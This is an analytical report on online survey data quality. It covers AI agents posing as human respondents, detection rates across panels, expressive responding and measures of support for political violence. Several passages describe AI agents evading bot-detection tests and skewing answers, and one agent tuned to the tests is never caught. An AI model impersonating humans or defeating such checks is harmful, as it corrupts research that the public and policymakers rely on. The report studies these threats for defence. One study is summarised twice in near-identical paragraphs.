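The distinction between completing a survey and belonging to a panel is valid, and Westwood partly concedes it in the paper's caveats. The complaint about code is only partly right, because Westwood published the code that generates and analyzes the answers and withheld only the scripts that submit them to survey software. Other researchers can therefore check the 99.8% figure, but not how the whole agent would perform on a live survey.

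In a second dispute in 2026, researchers again showed that bots could take part in online studies but not that any had. Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026), in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, examined the reaction times of 39 Prolific participants. Several had times that looked like computer simulations, without the occasional slow responses typical of people. Chetverikov (2026), in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, compared the data with a similar offline experiment and concluded that unusual reaction times do not imply bots. The original team accepted this in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, but released videos of bots performing three such tasks.

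### Measured rates

In the largest measurement, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents in 13 samples from 10 platforms. They used an automated tool to examine the software environment in which each respondent answered, and six behavioral measures as a second test. The tool flagged 11–16% of respondents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and 1% or fewer everywhere else.

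Prolific made the tool and paid for the study. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that two of the researchers are Prolific employees, that a third is a former adviser, and that the academics on the team said the company did not pay them. Westwood was invited to take part but declined, and objects that outsiders cannot check the tool. In a trial, it caught all 125 surveys completed by five AI systems and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people, but it might still miss an agent unlike those five. The people in the study had high approval ratings from earlier work, so they were probably less likely than others to cheat.

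Even the flagged answers may not have come from modern AI. They were careless and inconsistent, while the AI systems the team ran through the survey scored higher than humans on nearly every measure of quality. Gordon thinks older, scripted bots produced most of the flagged answers.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, got higher figures. They tried 12 tests on several AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. They kept the five tests that agents often failed and people rarely did, and counted any respondent who failed at least one as a possible AI agent.

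| Respondents | Number | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics Panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

Source: Zhang and colleagues.

The samples are small, so the margin of error for the Qualtrics figure is nearly 8 points, and chance could explain the gap between Prolific and the in-person group. The 2.4% may also be slightly too low, because the team picked the five tests partly for their low failure rate among the same 211 people.

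The gap between "1% or fewer" and "6% to 20%" on the panels other than Mechanical Turk probably exists mostly because the tests detect different things. Prolific's tool looks for automated software, while several of the university team's tests would also catch a person who reads the questions and pastes in text from a chatbot. That kind of help is common. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, about a third of some 800 Prolific users told researchers that they had used AI for written survey answers at least sometimes, and fewer than 10% used it very often. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reports a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question, although some of them may not have been using AI.

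The results could also be too low if the best agents passed every test undetected. Zhang and colleagues asked independent experts to build six agents without seeing the survey, and the tests caught all six. The tests also caught every agent that worked alone on an extended version of Westwood's instructions, which counts against the idea that his agent is undetectable. A seventh expert, who knew the tests and could practice on them, built an agent that the tests never caught. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with about 8 minutes for a person, and cost $6.23 for every $1 it earned.

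In a commentary in the same journal, *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) call that cost the only current protection against such agents and note that AI prices are falling fast. They go too far in treating the results as proof that bots have entered every major platform, since some respondents who failed may have been humans breaking the rules.

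Humans still cause more of the bad data. In Gordon's study, differences in the quality of human answers between platforms mattered several times as much as agents and AI help. Leib Litman, a cofounder of CloudResearch, describes similar findings in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. His team showed pictures to Mechanical Turk workers with a record of poor data, and 96% used the Indian English names for things, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant. This suggested that they were people rather than bots, and video interviews confirmed it.

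### What the panels do about it

Panel companies mainly try to make sure that each account belongs to one real person. Verasight's *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025) says the company requires a US mobile number from a paid carrier, compares members' details with public records such as the voter file, checks their location and limits how many surveys they take. These limits cap what an agent can earn. Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, says his company uses identity checks like those banks use, more than 50 screening checks and, since February 2026, the automated tool from Gordon's study. Prolific refunds customers twice what they paid for any participant the tool flags.

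Identity checks verify who opened an account, but a verified member can still have an AI agent answer the survey. Despite Verasight's checks, its members failed the AI tests more often than the in-person group did, though some of those who failed may have been people pasting text. Prolific bases its claim of 100% accuracy on its own testing. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* notes that no independent group has validated the platforms' defenses against people trying to beat them.

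Tchernichovski and Jacoby expect companies to adopt stricter checks using video and eye tracking, and warn that undocumented workers, political minorities and others with reason to avoid a registry would be the most likely to refuse. As with voter-file matching, a poll about AI that used these checks would probably lose many of the people who most distrust technology companies.

Probability panels are better protected, since a member who has an AI agent take the survey corrupts only their own response. *Public opinion trends in American society* makes the same point about long-running academic surveys and adds that face-to-face interviews nearly eliminate the problem.

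### Would fake answers make the backlash look larger or smaller?

The formula for careless respondents also applies to AI agents, with c as their share of the sample and q as the chance that an agent gives a particular answer. If 6% of respondents are agents, and all of them call AI good for society, a poll would find about 54% calling it bad when the true figure is 57%. Reversing such a poll would take many more fake respondents than reversing an election poll. Someone would have to add about 380 to a sample of 2,545 split 57% to 42%. A county poll about a data center, with 400 respondents who had signed up themselves and one side 5 points ahead, would take only about 20.

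AI agents without special instructions may lower estimates of rare attitudes, whereas careless people raise them. Westwood's agent never endorsed two items on a scale of the wish to see society thrown into disorder, probably because its developers had trained it not to. If 2% of people approved of an extreme act and 6% of respondents were such agents, the poll would show about 1.9% approval. Westwood says a simple edit to the instructions removed this tendency, so a hostile operator could inflate the figure instead.

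AI agents may also exaggerate the effects measured in split-sample tests. In an earlier experiment with people, 50% supported a US military strike on a non-democracy and 41% supported one on a democracy. With Westwood's agent, the figures were 57% and 23%, a gap of 34 points instead of 9. In most runs, the agent had correctly guessed what the researchers expected to find. In a second experiment, on welfare, the effect grew by only 3 points. The purpose of a test of whether "guardrails" make people accept a data center is just as easy to guess, so agents in the sample could exaggerate the result.

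Two studies have come close to testing a poll about AI. In one, Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. Respondents who failed the AI tests gave an average rating of 2.47, and those who passed gave 1.04. The average was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk, compared with 0.86 in the in-person group. Removing everyone who failed lowered the Mechanical Turk average to 1.22, and the remaining gap could have been due to chance. On Prolific, where 6% failed, a 1.43-point difference between those who failed and those who passed would raise the average by only about 0.09. The higher ratings might come from AI agents or from people who use AI on surveys and see nothing wrong with it, and it isn't possible to tell which from the data.

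*Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) describes running nine kinds of agent, 40 times each, through a survey about AI that 3,242 Americans on Prolific had also taken. The questions covered how much people trust AI, how often they use it and what risks they would take with it, and respondents also wrote down the first five things that AI brought to mind. Three of the agents ran on the researchers' own computer, which cost only electricity once they had the hardware. All nine were easier to tell from people by their written answers than by their ratings.

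That doesn't show that the agents rated AI as people do, because the team's measure adds up differences over 1,024 numbers for a written answer but only one for a rating. Written answers would therefore score as further from human ones even if each number differed by the same amount. A gap in trust ratings that looks small next to the gap in written answers could still be large enough to change a poll's result.

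Neither study asked about data centers, regulation or anger, so they don't show which way agents would answer such questions. A pollster could find out cheaply by running common agents through the questionnaire many times and counting how often they choose each answer. That would give q for every question, and tests like those of Zhang and colleagues would give a rough figure for c.

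## Do respondents mean what they say?

A real person who reads every question can still give an answer they don't believe. Suppose a poll asks whether data centers have doubled electricity bills in the respondent's state, where bills have barely changed, and four people say yes. The first clicked without reading. The second is a teenager who lies in surveys for fun. The third saw a misleading headline and believed it. The fourth knows that bills haven't doubled but strongly dislikes the technology companies and won't give an answer that helps them. Researchers call the fourth person's behavior expressive responding, which means giving an answer that the respondent doesn't believe, either to vent or to show which side they are on.

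Some respondents who endorse a false claim are neither lying nor convinced that it is true. Graham notes in *Trump's Big Lie* that many people who know very little about a subject endorse a false claim because it sounds plausible.

Polls count all these people the same way. Most research that tries to tell them apart is about American party politics, so it applies to AI only indirectly.

### Paying for the right answer

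Democrats and Republicans often describe the same economy differently. To find out whether they believe their own descriptions, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, asked members of a probability panel five factual questions in 2004 and another five in 2008, on subjects such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt. Randomly chosen respondents earned $1 for each correct answer in 2004 and $2 in 2008. George W. Bush was president in both years, so Republicans had a motive to understate economic problems and Democrats to overstate them.

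Among unpaid party supporters, 39.6% of answers were wrong in the direction that suited their party and 28.1% were wrong in the other direction. The difference, 11.5 points, measures how far party loyalty slanted the answers, and it fell to 6.1 points with payment. In 2008, a third group was not paid but was asked on screen to answer as accurately as they could. The slant that year was 9.9 points with neither payment nor the request, 3.8 with payment and 3.4 with the request. Each group had only 200 to 250 people, too few to show which method works better, but the request seems to have much of the same effect as payment.

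In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) also paid people for admitting they didn't know, and the gap between the parties shrank sharply. Without that payment, someone who doesn't know the answer has to guess, and may well guess in their own side's favor.

It is hard to say why paying respondents for accuracy changed their answers. They may have known the truth and hidden it, or they may not have known it, given the answer that suited their party, and thought harder when they were paid to be accurate. *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, a review of this research, concludes that party differences on factual questions often don't reflect sincere, considered beliefs, but that their cause is difficult to determine.

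### A question with an obvious answer

In January 2017, the White House press secretary claimed that Donald Trump's inauguration had drawn the largest crowd ever, although photographs showed otherwise. Within days, Schaffner and Luks (2017), in *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration*, surveyed 1,388 adults. They showed half the respondents unlabeled photographs of Trump's crowd and Barack Obama's much larger one, side by side, and asked which had more people. Among Trump voters, 15% chose Trump's crowd, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's voters and 3% of nonvoters.

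Just after Donald Trump's 2017 inauguration, Schaffner and Luks (2018) showed half of their survey sample photographs of the crowds at his inauguration and at Barack Obama's in 2009, and asked which photograph had more people. Obama's crowd was clearly larger, but 15% of Trump voters chose Trump's, compared with 2% of Clinton voters and 3% of nonvoters. Answering correctly required no political knowledge. The 2% and 3% give a rough estimate of careless answers, so about 12 of the 15 points were probably expressive, meaning that respondents knowingly gave a wrong answer to show support for Trump. The other half of the sample matched each photograph to its inauguration. Forty-one percent of Trump voters got that wrong, but this figure combines expressive answers with honest ignorance, since 21% of nonvoters got it wrong too.

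The experiment in *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?* (Schaffner and Luks, 2018) shows that expressive responding happens, but also that it has limits. 85% of Trump voters gave the answer that embarrassed their side, even during a public quarrel about that question. Ross and Levy repeated the experiment several years later and found the same effect, but smaller.

### The case that most answers are sincere

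*Telling the truth about believing the lies?* (Berinsky, 2017) used several experiments on political rumors, such as the claim that Obama is a Muslim, and found little expressive responding. *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie* (Graham and Yair, 2022) is the most thorough test of a single belief. It studied the false claim that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election, which many commentators suspected Republicans of endorsing only out of loyalty to Trump.

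Graham and Yair found that two prompts asking people to be honest made no detectable difference, and then tried betting. In November 2020, when Trump was still trying to overturn the election result, 26.6% of Republicans predicted that he would be president on January 21. The same respondents then chose between two tickets in a draw for $100, one that could win if Trump was president that day and one that could win if Biden was. The Trump ticket was chosen by 20.9%, so about a fifth of those who had predicted a Trump presidency did not really expect it. In July 2021, when some of Trump's supporters were predicting that he would return to office by the end of August, 14.9% of Republicans made this prediction with no money at stake, and 14.5% of a separate group made it with a chance of winning $500.

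When respondents are paid for correct answers, someone who distrusts universities may give the answer they expect the researchers to consider correct, even if they think it is wrong. Betting on who will be president avoids this problem because respondents don't have to guess what the researchers believe.

However, the bets were small. If each draw had one prize, a ticket was worth about ten cents on average, which may be too little to make anyone give up the pleasure of supporting their side. The test also can't distinguish sincere people from careless ones, because a person who isn't reading won't respond to a prize. In July 2021, 7.6% of Democrats predicted Trump's return. A few may have feared it, but many were probably clicking at random, since the sample came from Mechanical Turk, a website with a poor record on careless answers. If careless respondents were as common among Republicans,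 they would account for about half of the 14.9% of Republicans who predicted his return. Graham and Yair's conclusion that more than 90% of those Republicans were sincere is therefore too high, although most of the others were probably careless rather than expressive.

Graham later combined the data from 44 American studies. According to poliscidata's *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias*, expressive responding accounted for about a quarter of the measured differences between the parties. Paying for correct answers cut the differences by about a third. These figures may be a little low, since no method gets everyone to answer honestly. They measure the gap between the parties, not the share of people who misreport. Most of the partisan difference seems to remain after every attempt to remove it, so the evidence favors the view that most answers are sincere.

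Malka and Adelman's *Expressive Survey Responding* (2022) goes further and calls the evidence for insincere answers on divisive subjects "limited and ambiguous". It also argues that when people drop a claim under pressure, the claim was often just one of several they could use to justify a loyalty that hasn't changed. This could matter more for AI than insincerity does. Someone who opposes a data center because of electricity bills might, if shown that bills won't rise, object to its water use instead. The poll would correctly record their opposition but mislead readers about the reason for it.

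### Hiding an unpopular view

Some people hide a view because they expect others to disapprove. For example, a resident who would welcome a data center may tell an interviewer that they are undecided if their town is full of signs protesting it.

A list experiment tries to draw out such views by letting people answer without revealing what they think. Graham and Yair used one in their July 2021 survey. They showed some respondents four statements, including "I voted in the election" and "The Green Party came close to winning the election", and asked only how many they agreed with. Others saw the same four plus a fifth, "Joe Biden only won the election due to voter fraud". The first group agreed with 1.173 statements on average and the second with 1.455. Because respondents were assigned to the groups at random, the difference of 0.282 means that about 28% agreed with the fifth statement.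 Researchers can tell whether a particular person agreed with it only if that person agreed with all five statements or none.

Among Republicans, the list experiment put belief in the fraud claim at 52.7%, and a direct question put it at 55.0%. Graham and Yair found no statistically significant evidence of misreporting, but a list experiment would have missed a good deal of it. People differ in how many of the list's four irrelevant statements they agree with, and that variation adds noise to the estimate. With 3,869 participants, the experiment had a margin of error of about 5.7 points, the same as asking only about 250 people directly. The comparison between the two methods among Republicans had a margin of about 10 points. That is a serious problem because hidden views typically shift answers by less than 10 points, according to a review of decades of list experiments by Graeme Blair,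 Alexander Coppock and Margaret Moor.

Careless respondents distort the result as well. A person choosing at random averages 2 on a scale from 0 to 4 and 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 5, so random clickers raise the estimate as if half of them held the hidden view. In Graham and Yair's survey, 2.2% of those who saw five statements claimed to agree with all of them, including both that they had voted and that they had not known where to vote. List experiments of ordinary size are therefore no use for measuring something as rare as approval of violence.

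Survey methods that rely on anonymity are poorly suited to catching people who vent, because anonymity would not take away the inner reward of venting. Graham and Huber (2022), in *The Expressive Value of Answering Survey Questions*, found that most respondents get some satisfaction from expressing themselves in a survey, and that this has more to do with inner reward than with wanting to be heard.

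If some respondents hid their views on AI, polls would probably overstate the backlash slightly, because critics are in the majority on most questions, so supporters have more reason to keep quiet. Employees of companies that promote AI may instead feel pressure to hide criticism. Neither effect is likely to be large in polls that people complete alone on a screen, as nearly everyone did in AP-NORC's July survey.

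### Is AI a party question?

People can't use a question about AI to show support for their side unless they know which answer their side prefers, and in late 2024 few did. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and found that parties said little about AI in their platforms or social media posts. They also showed people fictional political speeches for or against AI. The speeches most affected people who had started with the opposite opinion, which brought the two camps closer together.

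American politicians have since taken sides, and voters have not always followed them. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that campaigns for regulation of AI companies, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, with extra interviews in six mostly Republican states. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports that about 80% wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harms to children, with strong support among both Trump's and Harris's voters. Sixty-two percent said states should be free to regulate AI use.

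Trump had recently signed an executive order aimed at a "minimally burdensome" national framework for AI, and Republican leaders in Congress had twice tried to block state regulation. A Republican who answered out of party loyalty would have sided with the companies. Yet in the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, Republican-leaning voters turned against a hypothetical Republican candidate who wanted to block state AI laws. In other states, that position did not reduce the candidate's support among Republicans.

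One reason may be that respondents didn't know Trump's position. In Prior and colleagues' experiment, answers seemed to be more partisan when the questions named the president, though the evidence was weak. Naming Trump in an AI poll may have a similar effect, as the early 2026 Politico poll on data centers suggested.

Still, Harris voters were 20 points more likely than Trump voters to oppose a nearby data center in Politico's July poll. If a quarter of that gap is expressive, as in the average study Graham examined, the sincere gap is 15 points. Even if all the exaggeration came from Harris voters, opposition in a sample split evenly between the two groups would be overstated by only 2.5 points. This calculation is rough, because most of those studies measured beliefs about facts, while the poll measured an opinion. But party loyalty could explain a large share of the backlash only if it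 distorted answers about AI far more than answers about the economy.

### Anger at elites

Some people may use questions about AI to vent a wider anger at the rich and powerful. Toscano and Stone showed respondents quotations about AI without saying who they came from. Forty-four percent agreed with Republican Senator Josh Hawley's statement that AI is "against the working man" and is installing "a rich and powerful elite". Thirty-two percent agreed and 31% disagreed with the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation. Agreement was highest, at 60%, with Pope Leo XIV's statement that the builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment.

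These results show that complaining about elites is a popular way to talk about AI, but not how many people would oppose AI if they had no such complaint. The Hawley quotation also combines several claims, and part of the 44% must come from respondents' usual tendency to agree.

A better test would check for what researchers call response substitution, which is answering the question one would have liked to be asked. A diner who enjoyed the food but hated the service may give the food a low rating if the survey asks only about food. Asking about the service first removes that temptation. Graham and Yair tried this by first asking some people whether electing Biden had been the wrong decision, and Republicans' belief in the fraud claim didn't change. A pollster could ask a random half of a sample for their opinion of technology billionaires before asking everyone about a data center. If opposition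 to the data center were lower in that half, some of the opposition in the other half would have been venting about billionaires.

If opposition stayed the same, anger at elites might still be the reason for it. That opposition would be sincere, because a person who opposes a data center out of distrust for its owner means what they say. The University of Virginia team found that people judge data centers by their opinion of the AI industry, which fits sincere distrust as well as it fits venting.

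Comments at the end of the Institute for Family Studies survey suggest that some respondents feel strongly about AI. Toscano and Stone tried to write neutral questions, but several respondents complained that the survey favored the industry, and one called it "clearly biased pro-AI". Dozens of comments about AI were negative and very few were positive. Toscano and Stone take this as evidence that their questions were not slanted against AI companies, and that multiple-choice answers don't capture how much many Americans hate AI.

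The comments don't firmly support either conclusion. People with strong views tend to see neutral material as biased against them. In a 1980s experiment, pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students watched the same television news reports, and each group thought the coverage favored the other side. Toscano and Stone also did not count or classify the comments systematically. A few dozen people are around 1% of the sample, and people with mild opinions rarely write comments.

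The comments are more useful as evidence of how some people treat a survey. Someone who wants to "push back" against the industry may choose the harshest answer. In this survey, 36% called AI "a big threat" and 35% called it "concerning", while 21% found it "intriguing" and 8% "exciting". If some of the 36% were only concerned and wanted to make a point, the 71% total for negative views would still be correct, but the share who see a big threat would be too high. Venting like this probably distorts measures of how strongly people feel more than measures of which side they are on.

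### What would change your mind?

If opposition to AI were mostly for show, a small payment should be enough to overcome it. The University of Virginia survey described earlier offers a test. It asked the 2,642 respondents who did not support a local data center to imagine that a technology company was negotiating with their local government over a one-time tax rebate for all residents, and to say how large a rebate would win their support. The median answer was $10,000.

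Answers rose with income, which suggests that people thought about them. The National Security Institute reports a median answer of $10,000 among people with household incomes under $75,000, $25,000 among those with incomes up to $150,000, and $50,000 above that. Richer people should want more because an extra dollar is less useful to them, and random answers would not show this pattern.

But the figures are a weak measure of what people would really accept. Nobody was going to receive a rebate, so respondents lost nothing by asking for too much. They were also told that the company was willing to negotiate, which gave them a reason to ask for more than the lowest amount they would take. Even without a negotiation, people tend to demand far more to accept a loss than they would pay to prevent it. The economists John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell found that they demanded about seven times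 as much in the average study. The 22% who wanted more than $1 million probably include people who would refuse any offer and people who objected to the question.

The wording is evidence for the opposite view, because respondents were asked what would make them "willing to say" that they supported the data center, which is a smaller concession than welcoming it. About a fifth of them had no opinion to begin with, so they would be conceding little.

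Survey answers that take no effort can differ widely from what people do. In Battiston and colleagues' survey, about 43% of respondents said they would sign a petition about AI and automation, but only about 3% signed on the website when given a link. This doesn't prove that those who said they would sign but didn't were insincere, because a person can intend to sign and then not bother.

The Virginia design also offered money only to people who did not support the data center, so it couldn't show whether supporters would find the offer insulting or alarming. In 1993, the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste store in their community, and 50.8% said yes. When the researchers added yearly compensation, the figure fell to 24.6%. A payment can persuade people that a project is dangerous, or lead them to see accepting it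 as a bad deal rather than a civic duty. To measure how a rebate changes support, a pollster would have to offer it to a random half of all respondents.

Offering money for accurate answers is a better test of sincerity, but it only works when later events can show who was right. After the 2024 election, Graham offered some people payment for accurate predictions about the economy, and PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* reports that he found no evidence of expressive responding. A pollster could do the same with people who expect AI to destroy jobs, by letting them bet on next year's unemployment rate. The method can't test fears of human extinction, because respondents couldn't be paid if their prediction came true.

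## How many people support political violence?

Published estimates of the share of Americans who approve of political violence range from about 1% to nearly 40%. This range is useful context for estimating how many approve of attacks over AI.

In the Harvard Institute of Politics' *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025), 39% of 18- to 29-year-olds called political violence acceptable in at least one circumstance. Maese and Ritter's *Youth, Loneliness and Political Violence in the U.S.* reports that 16% of adults in a Gallup survey of more than 20,000 in summer 2025 said it is "sometimes OK" to use violence for a political goal. The Network Contagion Research Institute, which tracks online threats, found in early 2025 that 38% of adults saw at least some justification for murdering Donald Trump and 31% for murdering Elon Musk, according to Fox News. An estimate near the bottom of the range comes from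 the Polarization Research Lab, directed by Sean Westwood, who built the survey-taking AI agent described earlier. Good Authority's *Very few Americans support actual political violence. Many more support intimidation* (2025) puts support for partisan murder in the lab's surveys at about 3% in late summer 2025.

The polls differ in the act they name, the target, the circumstances and the answers they count as support. These choices explain more of the variation in their results than differences in who took part.

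### Four results from one survey

A single survey can produce the whole range of estimates. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, have surveyed the same group of adults, drawn from a probability panel, every year since 2022. *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025* (Wintemute, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) describes the wave of May and June 2025, which 8,248 people completed. The questionnaire defined violence as physical force strong enough to cause pain or injury. It asked whether violence was never, sometimes, usually or always justified, first in general and then for specific objectives, such as stopping police violence or illegal immigration. It also asked people who accepted violence for at least one objective how willing they would be to commit it.

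| Answer counted as support | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| At least "sometimes justified" for at least one objective | More than 75% |
| "Usually" or "always justified" for at least one of 20 objectives | 35.6% |
| "Usually" or "always justified" in general | 2.5% |
| "Very" or "completely willing" to kill someone for an important political objective | 1.8% |

Source: Wintemute and colleagues.

The 35.6% figure is so much higher than 2.5% largely because it counts anyone who accepted at least one objective as a justification for violence. The most widely accepted objective, stopping illegal immigration, got 14.3%. The total also combines people with opposing aims. It includes the 10.1% who would justify violence to support women's reproductive rights and the 10.9% who would justify it to support the right to life. It also includes the 7.4% who would justify violence to keep borders open,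 along with the 14.3% who would justify it to stop illegal immigration.

The share of people who justify violence for at least one objective rises when researchers include more objectives. In the 2024 wave, it was 26.2% when they included 17 objectives and 32.3% when they included 20.

Each extra question also gives people another chance to click the wrong answer. If careful respondents slipped on 1% of the objectives, and the slips were independent, 18% of them would mistakenly justify violence for at least one of 20 objectives. The real effect is probably smaller, because mistakes tend to be concentrated among a few careless people.

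Some of the objectives could also involve lawful force. About 12% of respondents said violence was usually or always justified "to reinforce the police", and the questionnaire's definition of violence covers an officer pinning a suspect to the ground.

The choice of objectives can affect comparisons between groups as well as totals. In *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society*, Pear analyzed the 2022 wave and found that between 35% and 50% of Republicans, depending on the subgroup, justified violence for at least one of 17 objectives, compared with 25% to 27% of Democrats. Pear cautions that this result depends on which objectives the researchers listed. Fewer than 3% were very or completely willing to threaten, injure or kill anyone, and the parties did not detectably differ on that question.

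Harvard's 39% is also the share of young people who accepted political violence in at least one of the circumstances offered, of which there were five. The poll found that 28% accepted it when the government violates individual rights, and 10% to 12% accepted it in each of the other four, which included fraudulent elections and the failure of peaceful protest. Only 10% of respondents chose three or more circumstances. The average across all five is about 14%, close to Gallup's figure for all adults.

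More than two-thirds of the young people in the 39% chose the item about individual rights, which American schoolchildren learn were the reason for the Revolution. Harvard asked about "America today", which many such polls do not, so its respondents should not have been thinking of 1776. But they had to decide for themselves how serious the violation and the violence would be. The institute notes that this is one set of measures and that nobody has repeated the study.

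### "At least somewhat justified"

The Network Contagion Research Institute's figures include everyone who chose "somewhat justified" or anything stronger. The Washington Times (2025) reported a stricter count for left-of-center respondents. Among them, 55% saw at least some justification for killing Trump, but only about 21% said it would be completely or nearly completely justified. For killing Musk, the shares were 48% and about 12%.

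Even the lower figures are many times those of the Polarization Research Lab. Carelessness can't explain the whole difference. If 3% of people saw some justification for killing Trump, and 80% of careless respondents chose an answer that counted as seeing some, about 45% of the sample would have to be careless to produce 38%. Nearly every estimate for online panels is much lower, although the institute used a non-probability sample.

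Asking about a specific person whom respondents hate probably raises reported support too. The political scientists Scott Clifford, Lucia Lopez and Lucas Lothamer asked people which politician was doing the most harm to the country, then what it would be acceptable to do to that politician. Nearly 20% would accept sharing the politician's location online, Good Authority reports, while support for physical harm stayed low. In PRRI's *Political Violence in America* (2026), a survey by a research institute that studies religion and politics, only 5% approved of posting an unnamed opponent's home address or phone number so that others would harass the family. The two questions differ in other ways, but asking about a specific enemy gives people a reason to express hatred, and answering "somewhat justified" is an easy way to do so.

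The institute polled again after the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was assassinated on September 10, 2025. The Daily Wire's *Women Are More Likely To Support Political Assassinations, Poll Shows* reported that most Americans thought killing Trump or the New York politician Zohran Mamdani would be justified. Around that time, the Polarization Research Lab was finding 1% support for partisan murder. Only differences in the questions and scoring could explain the gap between these results, because no plausible change in public opinion would be that large.

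### Vague violence and particular crimes

In *Current research overstates American support for political violence*, Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022) tried to explain why polls found so much support for violence that is so rare. They counted 48 incidents of political violence in the United States in 2019, out of 1.2 million violent crimes.

They mainly criticized a question by the political scientists Nathan Kalmoe and Lilliana Mason, which asks how justified it is for the respondent's own party to use violence to advance its political goals "these days". The question doesn't define violence, so one person may picture a shove at a rally and another a murder. Respondents choose from "not at all", "a little", "a moderate amount", "a lot" and "a great deal", and researchers usually count every answer except "not at all" as support. Scored this way, a poll in which 31% of respondents clicked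 at random would show 24.8% support even if nobody supported violence.

Westwood and colleagues ran four experiments with about 4,900 Democrats and Republicans. In the first three, respondents read a short news story about an attack and then had to name the state where it happened. The researchers classed those who couldn't as disengaged.

Study 1 began two days after the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021, and used two stories based on real events. In one, a Democrat drove into Republicans registering voters in Florida, and in the other, a Republican drove through Democratic protesters in Oregon. Study 2 used an invented story about a murder in Iowa, in which the killer and the victim belonged to opposite parties. Study 3 repeated the murder story on YouGov's panel in November 2021. Some respondents in the first two studies read versions with no political motive.

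| | Study 1: driver | Study 2: murder | Study 3: murder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,002 | 1,023 | 1,863 |
| Couldn't name the state | 31% | 19% | 19% |
| **Support on the Kalmoe and Mason question** | | | |
| Everyone | 32% | 29% | 23% |
| Those who named the state | 21% | 26% | 19% |
| **Called the political attack in the story justified** | | | |
| Everyone | 21% | 10% | 10% |
| Those who named the state | 12% | 4% | 6% |
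| Those who couldn't | 38% | 34% | 28% |

Source: Westwood and colleagues, who gave the Kalmoe and Mason question a neutral middle option.

The paper's headline comparison is between a median of 18.5% for earlier published estimates and 2.9% for its own. It attributes much of the gap to disengaged respondents, but its own figures suggest that question wording mattered more. In Study 3, 23% of respondents supported violence on the vague question, and dropping those who failed the engagement test lowered that to 19%. Among the remaining respondents, about 6% said the murder was justified and about 3% said they supported the killer's actions. Of the 20-point fall, about 4 points came from removing disengaged respondents and 16 from changing the question.

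Removing disengaged respondents matters more when the question is specific, because so few engaged respondents approve. In Study 3, removing them cut the share who called the murder justified from 10% to 6%.

In Study 4, respondents chose a punishment, instead of giving an opinion, for a man convicted of a politically motivated crime against a member of the other party. The researchers randomly varied the crime. Most people wanted jail for throwing rocks that injured someone, though 20% to 25% thought community service was enough. Among people who passed an engagement test, 3.8% chose community service for arson, 4.6% for assault with a deadly weapon and 2.6% for murder. Most people who passed the test wanted the murderer to spend more than 20 years in prison.

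Much of what these polls record as support for political violence may have little to do with politics. In Study 1, 21% of respondents called the political attack justified, and 21% said the same of the version without a political motive. Respondents' answers also did not consistently depend on whether the attacker belonged to their party.

Study 3 also tested for insincere answers. The researchers identified partisan cheerleaders (3.6% of the sample) with the question about inauguration crowds from Schaffner and Luks' experiment, and survey trolls (2.7%) with a question about shark bites. Both groups supported violence more than other respondents did, but removing them barely changed average support.

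Disengaged respondents had a larger effect on the links between answers. On the vague question, people with the most aggressive personalities were 82 percentage points more likely to support violence than those with the least aggressive. The gap fell to 67 points when only people who passed the test were counted, and to 20 when the question was also made specific. This is a reason to doubt one of the Network Contagion Research Institute's main claims, that support for assassination and for destroying Tesla dealerships clustered in a "coherent belief system". Careless people who say yes to everything can produce such a cluster.

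### Kalmoe and Mason's reply

Four months later, Kalmoe and Mason, in *A holistic view of conditional American support for political violence*, said the paper attacked a straw man. They said it relied on short media reports instead of their book, which they had sent the paper's writers months earlier. The book had already reported that only a small minority holds violent views on most questions. It included two dozen questions, some about specific acts, and follow-ups asking people what they meant by violence.

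They also argued that their results varied too much for inattention to explain them. Only 1% of respondents reported engaging in physically aggressive political behavior, while 80% endorsed the violence of the American Revolution. People clicking at random would not give such different answers to different questions.

Careless answers can't have added more than one point to a question on which only 1% said yes. They could have added more to some of Kalmoe and Mason's other questions, because the share of careless people who appear to say yes depends on the answer options. That share is far higher on a scale where four of the five options count as support. The range of results therefore shows that most respondents were reading, but it doesn't rule out a large error on particular questions.

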